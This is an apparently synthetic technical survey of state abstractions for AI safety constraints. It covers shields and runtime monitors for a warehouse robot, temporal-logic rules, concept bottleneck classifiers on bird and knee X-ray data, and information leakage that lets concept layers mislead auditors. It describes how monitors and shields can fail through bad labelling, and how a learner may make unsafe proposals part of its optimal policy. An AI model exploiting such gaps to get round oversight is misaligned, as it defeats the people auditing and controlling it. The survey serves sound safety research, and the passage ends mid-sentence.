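# Explicit State Abstractions for Stating and Monitoring Constraints on AI Systems

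## What a state abstraction is and where a constraint can attach to it

An AI system that steers a car, plays a game or answers a question turns raw input, such as camera pixels or text, into an action or an output. Many systems do this with an *end-to-end policy*, a single learned model whose intermediate steps don't have to make sense to a person. In other systems, one component describes the input by working out which objects are in view and where they are, or which named properties the input has, and another component uses that description to produce the action or output. The description is a *state abstraction*. It keeps some distinctions between situations and discards the rest.

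State abstractions matter for AI safety because the rules people want a machine to follow tend to be about people, vehicles, files and payments, and an end-to-end policy has no variables for these that a rule could refer to. A state abstraction can provide those variables, but it may also leave out information the system needs to do its job well. We therefore need to find out whether state abstractions make rules easier to write, check and enforce, and how much capability the system loses by using them.

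### A two-metre rule

Suppose a warehouse robot with a camera must stay at least two metres from people. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is a list of 921,600 numbers. To state the rule over pixels, somebody would have to write a formula that identifies every list showing a person closer than two metres, whatever their posture, clothing or lighting, and even if a shelf half hides them. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, make this point about a car that must brake for stop signs. They add that if anyone could write such a formula, machine learning would be unnecessary, since the formula would already be a detector.

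Now suppose the robot's software produces a list of objects, each with a type and a position on the floor. The rule can then be written in one line: every person on the list must be at least two metres from the robot. Xie and colleagues similarly train a second network to detect stop signs, so their rule becomes "if the detector outputs yes, the controller must output decelerate".

The difficulty is now in the detector. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) think it should be straightforward to specify that a vehicle keeps a minimum distance from any object. But they ask what the specification would be for the module that tells humans from other objects, and suggest that a formal one may not be possible. The robot's rule is about people, so it depends on such a module. If the designer can accept a robot that also keeps two metres from pallets, the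 rule can cover all objects and depend much less on the detector.

### States, actions and labels

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them. A *raw state* $s$ is the unprocessed sensor data, here the last few camera frames. An *action* $a$ is something the robot can do next, such as rolling forward one metre or standing still. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule, usually learned, that picks an action given the state.

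A state abstraction is then a map $f: S \to X$ from raw states to abstract states, as in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017). Many raw states share one abstract state. For example, the robot's object list is the same whether the person in front of it wears a red coat or a blue one. The *labelling function* $\hat f$ is the procedure, such as hand-written code or a trained network, that computes the abstraction in practice. Its output can differ from that of $f$, since $f$ gives people's actual positions and $\hat f$ gives the positions the detector outputs.

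A *constraint* is a set $C$ of permitted pairs of abstract state and action. The set contains "person 2.5 metres ahead, stand still" but not "person 2.5 metres ahead, roll forward one metre". *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton et al., 2020) expresses such a set as a function that takes the detected object positions and a proposed action and returns 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe.

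### Two conditions for the constraint to have its intended meaning

Write $T(s)$ for the actions that are truly safe in raw state $s$, and $C(x)$ for the actions that the constraint permits under the description $x$. A component that applies the constraint only ever has the label to go on, so in state $s$ it permits the actions in $C(\hat f(s))$. What the designer wants is

$$C(\hat f(s)) = T(s) \quad \text{for every raw state } s.$$

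For this to hold, the labelling function must be correct, $\hat f(s) = f(s)$, at least wherever an error would change the permitted actions. Reporting a person at seven metres who stands at six does no harm if the same actions are permitted at both distances. The abstraction must also distinguish any two states that require different sets of permitted actions. If $f(s) = f(s') = x$, the constraint assigns both states the same set $C(x)$, which can equal both $T(s)$ and $T(s')$ only if those two sets are equal. When both conditions hold, we can define the right constraint by setting $C(x)$ to the set of safe actions shared by every state $s$ with $f(s) = x$.

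The labelling fails if, for example, a worker crouches beside a pallet and the detector misses them. The list then contains no person, so every distance check passes and the robot keeps driving without breaking the rule as written. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their method can keep a system out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

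Researchers long ignored this problem. Hunt and colleagues criticised existing methods in 2020 for taking object positions straight from the simulator's internal state, and *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) reported that the vast majority of work combining deep reinforcement learning with formal task descriptions still ignored errors in the labelling function. One response is to represent the uncertainty explicitly, as in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), where the labelling function outputs a probability for each statement about the world instead of a yes or no. Hunt and colleagues instead assume that every detected position lies within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one. If the robot knows its own position and $\varepsilon$ is 30 centimetres, keeping a measured distance of at least 2.3 metres guarantees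 a true distance of at least 2 metres. This accounts for small errors in a detected person's position, but it doesn't help with the crouching worker, whose position is missing altogether.

The merging condition can fail even with a perfect detector. Suppose the object list records current positions but not speeds, and it shows a person 3.5 metres ahead. The robot could roll forward one metre over the next second. If the person is standing still, the gap afterwards is 2.5 metres and the move is safe. If the person is walking towards the robot at one metre per second, the gap is 1.5 metres and the move breaks the rule. The camera frames differ between the two cases but the object list is the same, so no constraint written over that list can get both right.

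Adding speeds to the list repairs this. The alternative is to be cautious and permit only what is safe in every raw state behind the description:

$$C(x) = \bigcap_{s \,:\, f(s) = x} T(s).$$

If nobody in the warehouse walks faster than one metre per second, the cautious rule forbids the forward move whenever a person is closer than four metres, although three would do for someone standing still. The robot stays safe but gets less done. In bad cases the intersection is empty. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a point circles the origin with a disc-shaped obstacle in the middle. Any path that starts outside the disc stays outside it. The paper lays a square grid over the plane, treats all points in a cell alike, and marks a cell unsafe if it touches the obstacle or if any point in it leads to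 a cell already marked. With cells one unit wide, the marking spreads until no safe cell remains. The paper then describes the same points by angle and radius. The radius never changes along a path, so the marking doesn't spread and the safe region remains. A finer square grid might also have worked, with more computation, but the better choice of variables made it unnecessary.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) finds the same asymmetry in a much more general setting. Its guarantee that the agent stays within its permitted risk holds for any finite abstraction that keeps the dynamics the rule depends on. Its guarantee that the agent can still reach nearly the best reward available to a safe policy also requires each history of abstract states and actions to correspond to at most one history of raw states. Merging states therefore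 reduces the agent's reward but not its safety, provided the designer handles the merging cautiously.

It also makes the future harder to predict. A process has the *Markov property* if what happens next depends only on the current state and action. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which merging two states destroys this property, so what follows the merged state depends on earlier actions. The robot's position list also lacks the Markov property, because where a person will be in a second depends on where they were a second ago.

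An abstraction can be good for earning reward and still omit a distinction that a constraint needs. Much of the theory concerns which groupings of states preserve the best policy. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it is enough that merged states share a best action and the value of that action, but sharing the best action alone is not always enough. Neither condition covers the other actions, so both allow merging two states even if the second-best action injures somebody in only one of them.

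### Inside the policy or beside it

A designer can put the abstraction inside the policy, so that the robot chooses its action from the object list alone, without direct access to the camera. The policy is then $\pi(s) = \rho(\hat f(s))$, where $\rho$ picks the action. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) builds game-playing agents this way. The software extracts objects from frames, computes relations such as distance and speed from the objects, and uses a decision tree that a person can read to choose an action from those relations.

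The policy can also take raw pixels as input while a separate component uses the object list to check each action against the constraint. In Hunt and colleagues' system, the policy learns from whole images and the detector needs to find only the objects that matter for safety, so objects that affect only the reward don't need labels.

The two arrangements support different conclusions. With the abstraction inside the policy, an auditor learns something about the reasons for the robot's actions. $\rho$ responds the same way to any two situations with the same description, so if the list contains no clothing colours, $\rho$ cannot respond to them. The auditor can also search $\rho$ for descriptions under which it picks a forbidden action. But this conclusion covers only $\rho$, not the labelling function. If the detector misses people in dark coats, clothing colour still affects the robot's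 behaviour because those people are left off the list. The conclusion also assumes that each entry carries only the information its name suggests, and learned concept layers often carry more, a problem known as leakage. Readable reasons can also be bad ones, because nothing in the arrangement itself stops $\rho$ from driving at people.

With a checker beside the policy, an auditor learns about the robot's behaviour but almost nothing about the reasons for it. If the checker can block actions and both conditions hold, the robot never carries out a forbidden action, even if the network proposes one at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) points out that choosing unsafe actions can be part of the learner's optimal policy if it gets the ordinary reward when the checker swaps an unsafe action for a safe one. Giving the learner a penalty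 instead doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, so the checker has to stay on after training.

A shield can block an agent's actions, while a monitor typically only detects violations. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite record of a system's run and yields a verdict. A *runtime monitor* on the robot would log that the gap fell to 1.8 metres, and perhaps sound an alarm. A *shield* can also intervene, either by giving the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or by replacing the agent's chosen action only if it is unsafe. Both devices can treat the policy as a black box, as *Follow the STARs* (2025) notes for shields, and this is their main attraction when the policy is a large neural network.

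Unlike a monitor, a shield needs a model of what people and robots can do next, because it has to step in while a safe action still exists. A robot moving at speed cannot stop on the spot, so a shield that reacts once the gap is down to two metres reacts too late. Engineers compute the shield from the model in advance, and Könighofer and colleagues stress that the guarantee is always relative to this model.

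### Rules that span several steps

Some rules concern a sequence of situations. *Linear temporal logic* is the usual language for them. At each time step the labelling function outputs which of a fixed set of simple statements are true, such as "near" (a person is within three metres) or "stopped" (the robot is stationary), and a run of the system becomes a sequence of such sets. The logic adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". $\mathbf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ holds *always*, at every step from now on. $\mathbf{X}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at the *next* step. $\mathbf{F}\,p$ means that $p$ holds *eventually*, at this step or some later one. So

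$$\mathbf{G}(\text{near} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{stopped})$$

requires that whenever a person is near, the robot is stationary one step later. To check it, go along the run and confirm at each position that either nobody is near or the robot is stationary at the following position.

If the robot can brake within a single step, this rule is still a set of permitted pairs, in which braking is the only permitted action when somebody is near. Other rules also depend on what happened earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens, where the current situation alone isn't enough to determine which actions are allowed. The abstract state then needs some memory, in this case a count of the seconds since the valve opened. For the class of rules that shields usually enforce, a finite amount of memory is always enough to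 make the constraint a set of permitted pairs again.

*Safety properties* are rules of the form "this never happens". Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, define them precisely. If a run breaks a safety property, there is an identifiable point by which it has done so, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. "The robot never comes within two metres of a person" is a safety property. Alpern and Schneider call rules such as "the robot eventually reaches its charging dock" *liveness properties*. However long the robot has wandered, it might still arrive. They prove that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Adding a deadline, as in "the robot reaches the dock within ten minutes", makes the rule a safety property, because a robot that hasn't arrived by then has broken it permanently.

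The distinction limits what a monitor can report. Leucker and Schallhart use the verdicts true, false and inconclusive. For "always at least two metres", the verdict is inconclusive until a violation makes it false, and it can't become true while the robot is still running. For "eventually at the dock", the verdict is inconclusive until the robot arrives and makes it true, and it can't become false. If the warehouse logs show no violation of the distance constraint for a year, the verdict on it is still inconclusive. The logs are decent evidence about how the robot will behave doing the same work in the same building, but they don't prove that it will keep its distance in future.

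### Four points of comparison

Whether a state abstraction is worth using depends on four criteria, which apply equally to an image classifier, a car or a language model. *Specification* is whether a person can write the intended rule in the abstraction's vocabulary, and which rules cannot be expressed in it. *Auditing* is what an outsider can learn about the system's reasons and behaviour from the abstract states and the component that uses them. *Enforcement* is whether anything can block a forbidden action before it takes effect, and how much that depends on an accurate labelling function and a correct model of the surroundings. *Capability loss* is any reduction in accuracy, reward, task completion or speed, or any increase in computing time, caused by the abstraction or its enforcement. It should be measured against an end-to-end policy on the same task.

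## Concept bottleneck models for bird photographs and knee X-rays

Image classifiers are a good first case because they take no actions and researchers can measure their accuracy on a fixed set of pictures. A radiologist who grades arthritis in a knee X-ray looks for signs such as bone spurs or a narrowed gap between the bones, then chooses a grade based on them. Similarly, a *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a value for each item on a list of human-named properties, or *concepts*, and then predicts the label from those values alone.

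In 2009, Kumar and colleagues used this design to recognise faces, and Lampert and colleagues used it to identify animals. End-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than both, so using readable concepts seemed to mean accepting more mistakes. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the design its name and modern form, and tested whether this trade-off still held when the concept predictor was a modern neural network.

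### The model and three ways to train it

Their recipe starts from any end-to-end network. The designer resizes one layer so that it has exactly one unit per concept, and adds a term to the training objective that pulls each unit towards its concept's label. That layer divides the network into two parts:

$$x \xrightarrow{\;g\;} \hat c \xrightarrow{\;f\;} \hat y$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\hat c$ is the list of $k$ predicted concept values and $\hat y$ is the predicted label. The concept predictor $g$ is a labelling function, and $\hat c$ is the abstract state it computes. The label predictor $f$ takes $\hat c$ as its input, not the image, so the abstraction is part of the system's computation rather than separate from it.

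Each training image must be annotated with its true concepts $c$ and its true label $y$. A *concept loss* $L_C$ penalises differences between $\hat c$ and $c$, and a *task loss* $L_Y$ penalises differences between $\hat y$ and $y$. Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes.

In *independent* training, $g$ learns to predict concepts from images while $f$ separately learns to predict labels from the true concepts. The finished model then feeds $g$'s predictions to $f$, which has never encountered them before. In *sequential* training, $g$ learns first and $f$ learns from $g$'s predictions, so $f$ can adapt to the mistakes $g$ tends to make. *Joint* training fits both parts at once by minimising, over all training examples,

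$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much concept accuracy counts in training. When $\lambda$ is zero, the concept labels have no influence and the model is an ordinary end-to-end network. As $\lambda$ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. At intermediate values, training can move a concept's predicted value away from its label if that helps predict $y$.

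### Accuracy on X-rays and birds

The medical data consisted of 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows people at risk of knee arthritis. The task was to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. Radiologists had assessed the ten concepts, which described bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone at particular places in the knee. Radiologists also use these signs to decide the grade.

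The bird data came from CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species that has since become the standard test for these models. Crowdworkers had labelled each photograph for 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labelled "black wings", they gave every crow photograph that label. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112 concepts.

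| Model | X-ray grade error | Bird species error | X-ray concept error | Bird concept error | Species error, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% | – | – | 62.7% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% | 48.2% |

The X-ray columns give root mean square error, roughly the typical size of a mistake. Errors are in steps on the four-step scale for the grade and in standard deviations for the concepts.

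On X-rays the bottleneck cost nothing. All three versions did at least as well as the end-to-end model, and the sequential one needed only about a quarter of the training data to match it. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified setting in which all relations are linear. Let $d$ be the number of input dimensions, and let $r$ be the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the label. As the training set grows, the error of an independent bottleneck beyond the unavoidable minimum, divided by the same quantity for an end-to-end model, is at most

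$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}.$$

If there are far fewer concepts than pixels and $r$ is a quarter, this is about one fifth. A short list of cleanly measured concepts can therefore make learning easier.

On bird photographs, the bottleneck did lower accuracy, by amounts ranging from 2.4 percentage points with joint training to nearly 7 with sequential training. The concept error was about 3%, or three or four wrong values among the 112 concepts for each photograph.

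Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicts the concepts alongside the species without routing the species prediction through them. It had the lowest species error, 16.2%, but changing a predicted concept has no effect on the predicted species, so the concepts cannot be used to control the prediction. Reading concepts out of an already trained end-to-end network was less accurate, with an average error of 9.3% on birds and 0.680 on X-rays.

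The last column of the table comes from a test with altered backgrounds. Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene. They gave each species its own kind of background in training, so all robins might appear against the sky, and then shuffled the pairings for the test. The end-to-end model had learned to rely on the background and misclassified 62.7% of the birds. The bottleneck models relied on it less because many species share each concept, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds in training. They still misclassified about half the birds. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to give the same protection.

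### Correcting a concept

Because the label depends on the image only through $\hat c$, a person can overwrite a predicted concept and let $f$ recompute the label. This is called an *intervention*. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak. Changing only its size from medium to large may change the predicted species from crow to raven.

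To see how this works, suppose $f$ is a linear layer, as it was in Koh and colleagues' bird models, and take some invented weights. Let $b$, $k$ and $l$ be the predicted values of "black plumage", "black beak" and "large", each between 0 and 1, and let the scores be

$$\text{crow} = 2b + 2k, \qquad \text{raven} = 2b + 2k + 4l - 2.$$

The photograph shows a raven at a distance, and $g$ outputs $b = 1$, $k = 1$ and $l = 0.2$. The crow score is 4 and the raven score is 2.8, so the model predicts a crow, with a probability of about 77% if these are the only two candidates. A birdwatcher compares the bird with the fence post it is sitting on and sets $l$ to 1. The raven score rises to 6 and the crow score stays at 4, so the model now predicts a raven with a probability of about 88%.

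An auditor can also use the weights to see how this $f$ separates crows from ravens in every other photograph. The two scores differ only in the term for size, so $f$ chooses between the two species by size alone, and its choice switches at $l = 0.5$.

Koh and colleagues measured the benefit of such corrections by simulating a person who always supplies the right value. On X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had a slightly higher error than the others before any corrections and the lowest error after all ten, which makes sense because its $f$ had learned from true concepts. In a joint model with a very low $\lambda$, corrections slightly increased the error because the model's concept values were too far from their labels for true values to help $f$.

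For the bird photographs, the simulated person corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and only for parts visible in the photograph. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups of corrections, partly because the order was random and many corrections were irrelevant to the bird. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic, since real people make mistakes and birds of one species don't all look the same.

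### What an auditor gains and what the design demands

An auditor can read the concept values behind any prediction, inspect how $f$ weighs them, and test what would have changed the outcome. Rules relating concepts to labels also become easy to write and check. For example, a hospital could require that the model never output the highest grade when it predicts neither bone spurs nor narrowing, and test $f$ against that rule without any X-rays. This test covers only $f$, so mistakes in $g$ and leakage can still undermine it.

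The answers also describe how the model behaves, not what would happen to the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany severe arthritis without causing it. Changing the model's value for swelling can change the predicted grade even if reducing the patient's swelling would not improve the disease.

Rules can refer only to concepts in the model's vocabulary. The Osteoarthritis Initiative's records covered 18 clinical signs, but Koh and colleagues removed eight of them, including cysts, because they were too rare to predict well and made the grade predictions worse. A rule for the resulting model therefore can't refer to cysts. The accuracy figures understate this limitation, because rare signs may be exactly the ones a safety rule needs to cover.

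Labelling CUB took 312 judgements on each of 11,788 photographs, about 3.7 million in all, and the workers were not bird experts. Some called a belly red where others called it rufous. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the majority-vote labels with the original marks on each photograph and found that they agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Restricting the comparison to marks the workers were sure of raised this only to 84%. The majority vote marks a leg colour as present when the legs are out of view, and it erases differences between males and females.

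This affects whether the list of concepts is sufficient for the task. Under the majority vote, each species has a unique combination of concepts, so the true combination always identifies the species. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the marks for each individual photograph, the best one identified only 37.5% of the birds. They don't treat this as a strict upper limit, because the marks contain errors and a photograph contains more detail than a yes or no can record. But it is far below the 80% that Koh and colleagues' joint model reached.

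The design also needs people who can supply correct values, and this may be the hardest requirement to meet at scale. A radiologist can judge a bone spur, but a radiologist's time costs money. The bird experiments avoided the need for people by taking corrections from the majority-vote labels, which would sometimes differ from the value a person would enter after looking at the photograph.

### Cheaper concepts

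Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid labelling the training images with concepts. They start with a trained network. For each concept, they use 50 pairs of images from a separate collection to find the direction in the network's internal representation that separates images with the concept from images without it. An image's concept values are its positions along these directions, and a simple linear predictor turns them into a label. If no images labelled with concepts are available, the directions can come from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which can turn the word "stripes" into a direction.

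The accuracy lost this way depends heavily on the task. On birds, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 58.8%. On CIFAR-100, which contains small pictures in 100 everyday categories, it fell from 70.1% to 52.0%, or to 60.0% with concepts from CLIP. Models using only eight concepts to judge skin lesions scored 0.947 on one dataset, down from 0.963, and 0.736 on another, down from 0.821, where 1 is a perfect score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe both skin-lesion results as matching the original model, which is fair for the first but generous for the second. They also warn that CLIP is less reliable on specialist concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for.

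Their most useful result for constraints is that people can improve a model by deleting concepts from it. They trained models on misleading data, such as pictures of keyboards that always included a cat, and showed 30 volunteers the ten concepts that counted most towards the affected category. The volunteers deleted the concepts that made no sense, which took about 34 seconds per model. Accuracy on that category, tested on pictures without the misleading cue, rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting concepts at random lowered it slightly. Retraining on suitable pictures would have raised it to 82.4%. So a person can apply a rule like "a cat is no evidence of a keyboard" to the whole model without new data and get about half the benefit of retraining.

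In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) automate the list of concepts as well. They ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each category, filter out duplicates and near-synonyms of the category names, and train one unit per remaining concept to respond to the images that CLIP matches to it. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 74.3% on birds and from 76.1% to 72.0% on ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand categories that earlier bottlenecks could not scale to. Part of the loss comes from keeping the final layer sparse so that people can read it. A network with a sparse final layer and no concepts scored 74.4% on ImageNet.

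Automatic concepts are harder for experts to correct because, as *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out, they may not match the vocabulary the experts use. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues found a more basic flaw in the label-free design. Both steps are linear, and two linear steps in a row amount to one, so the concepts in between may not constrain the label at all. Such models scored above 85% on a 100-category version of ImageNet even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters. Adding a non-linear step to the concept predictor made the choice of concepts matter again.

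Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues keep the human labels and enlarge the layer. Their *concept embedding model* computes two vectors for each concept, $\hat c^+$ for "present" and $\hat c^-$ for "absent", and a probability $\hat p$ that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

$$\hat p\,\hat c^+ + (1-\hat p)\,\hat c^-.$$

A person corrects the concept by setting $\hat p$ to 1 or 0, and training includes random corrections so that the model learns to respond to them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that the model is at least as accurate as ordinary networks. The auditor reads $\hat p$, but the label depends on vectors that can hold much other information. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that the design favours accuracy over interpretability.

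### Accuracy in 2026

When the list of concepts is complete, concept bottleneck models now lose almost no accuracy on the standard tests. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared several designs on CUB and on AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animals, and repeated the comparison with most of the concepts removed. One design, the *hard bottleneck*, passes only a yes or no for each concept to the label predictor. Their own model adds a *residual channel*, a path to the output that bypasses the named concepts.

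| Accuracy | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Hard bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual channel | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

When the list is short, the hard bottleneck loses 17 points on birds and 24 on animals. The nine animal concepts leave out too much information, since even their true values would identify only 76.2% of the animals. On birds, most of the loss comes from mispredicted concepts, because the true values of the 22 concepts would identify 84.9% of the birds, and there are few other concepts to compensate for the errors. The choice of concepts also matters. In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, a sequentially trained model that ranks concepts by usefulness reached 72.1%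 on birds with the top 16 and 73.8% with all 112. The networks differ, so these figures can't safely be compared directly with Marcou and colleagues' results.

Concept bottlenecks are still less accurate than unrestricted classifiers on broader tasks. Tapli and colleagues compared their corrected, non-linear bottleneck with an unrestricted classifier that used the same image features. The bottleneck scored 85.5% and the classifier 91.3% on the 100-category version of ImageNet. On Places365, a scene-recognition task, they scored 35.4% and 47.3%. A stronger image network and a different model for scoring the concepts closed most of the gap on ImageNet, where the bottleneck reached 96.1% and the classifier 96.6%.

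The residual channel recovers accuracy when nobody can list every relevant concept, but it can also make a person's corrections less effective. Marcou and colleagues link the concepts and the residual channel statistically, so that correcting a concept also updates the related residual values, and they train the model to predict well after corrections. Its accuracy rose above 90% when all 22 bird concepts were corrected. When they enlarged the channel from 20 variables to 500 and left out that training, correcting the concepts barely changed the accuracy. The concept predictions were about as good as before, so a designer who checked only those would not have noticed the problem.

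## Information leakage through concept bottlenecks

*Leakage* is any information in the concept layer beyond what the concepts' names mean. It can occur even in a model without a residual channel, because a concept value is usually a number between 0 and 1, and its exact size can encode facts unrelated to the concept.

### A crow at 0.9 and a raven at 0.8

Suppose a model must tell crows from ravens and its only concept is "black wings". Both species have black wings, so the true answer is "yes" for every photograph and can't separate them. But suppose the concept predictor outputs 0.9 for crows and 0.8 for ravens, and the label predictor computes

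$$\text{score} = 40\,\hat c - 34,$$

where a positive score favours crow and a negative one favours raven. A crow gets a score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88% for crow. A raven gets −2, which corresponds to 88% for raven. The model is right about both birds, using a concept on which they don't differ.

An auditor who reads each value as a yes or a no sees "yes" both times and can't explain why the labels differ. Testing the label predictor separately doesn't help much. With the concept set to 1, the score is 6 and the label is crow. With it set to 0, the score is −34 and the label is raven. The auditor would conclude that the model labels every bird with black wings a crow, but it labels ravens correctly because their concept value is 0.8, which the test never tried. The model would also pass this test for the rule "photographs with the same concept answers must get the same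 label", even though it breaks the rule by giving crows and ravens different labels when the answer for both is "yes".

A correction can also make the prediction worse, even when it is true. If a birdwatcher looks at the raven, confirms that its wings are black and sets the value to 1, the label changes from raven to crow, with a probability above 99%. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains that corrections can reduce accuracy because setting a concept to 1 erases whatever else its value encoded. In the paper's example, a model might rate "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and "tail" slightly above "fur" for dogs, so the label predictor can distinguish them just by comparing the two values.

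Joint training favours such values. Suppose the concept predictor would otherwise output 0.9 for both birds, and measure each loss as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Lowering the raven's value to 0.8 raises the average concept loss from 0.105 to 0.164, but it can reduce the task loss from 0.693, the loss from random guessing, to 0.127. The weight $\lambda$ on the concept loss would have to be almost 10 to offset that reduction. Even then, a smaller gap between the two values, combined with larger weights in the label predictor, would lower the total loss.

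### The demonstrations of 2021

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage using the knee X-rays of Koh and colleagues, but trained each model with only one of the original ten concepts. For comparison, they trained a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. If only the concept gets through the bottleneck, the model should do about as well as this predictor.

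| Input to the label predictor | Grade error with one concept | Grade error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted concepts, joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Predicted concepts, sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Predicted concepts, independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concepts | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did nearly as well with one concept as with ten, so most of the information it used to grade a knee can't have been the concept. Margeloiu and colleagues judged the sequential and independent models to be close enough to the true-concept predictor, and suggested that independent training may be the only regime that works as intended. But the sequential model's error was 0.02 to 0.09 lower than the true-concept predictor's for nine of the ten concepts, which suggests that sequential training leaks information too.

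Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a value. On bird photographs, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. This is weaker evidence, since they suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

Shortly afterwards, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training does leak. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a concept predictor on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were both false for every remaining image. A second network used the two predicted values to classify each digit as odd or even, and reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

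This happens because a predicted probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the probabilities still contain information about where each image lies relative to the rest, and the second network can learn from it. Training pressure towards the task can't be the cause, because the concept predictor had never seen the odd-or-even labels.

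Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a needed concept is missing. They generated data with three unrelated yes/no concepts and a label that was "yes" if at least two of them were, then gave the model only the first two concepts. Half the time these two agree, which determines the label. When they disagree, the label equals the missing concept and one can only guess, so the best possible accuracy from the true values of the two concepts is 75%. A jointly trained model with just two concept units scored above 90%. Each unit carried information about the third concept as well as its own. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't fix this, because the spare unit didn't reliably pick up that concept and the other two still carried some information about it.

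### Measuring leakage

These experiments detect leakage by comparing accuracies. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as an amount of information:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

Here $H(y \mid c)$ is the *entropy* of the label given the true concepts, meaning the uncertainty about the label that remains once the concepts are known. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the predicted values are also known. If crows and ravens are equally common, knowing that a bird has black wings leaves one bit of uncertainty about which it is. Also knowing that the model's output was 0.8 removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

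Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two terms by training one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. In tests on synthetic data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates fell as the leakage did in nearly all settings, most steadily with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. An auditor should treat a low estimate with more caution than a high one, because the second classifier may have failed to find the extra information.

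Parisini and colleagues divide leakage according to what the extra information is about. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the two kinds as

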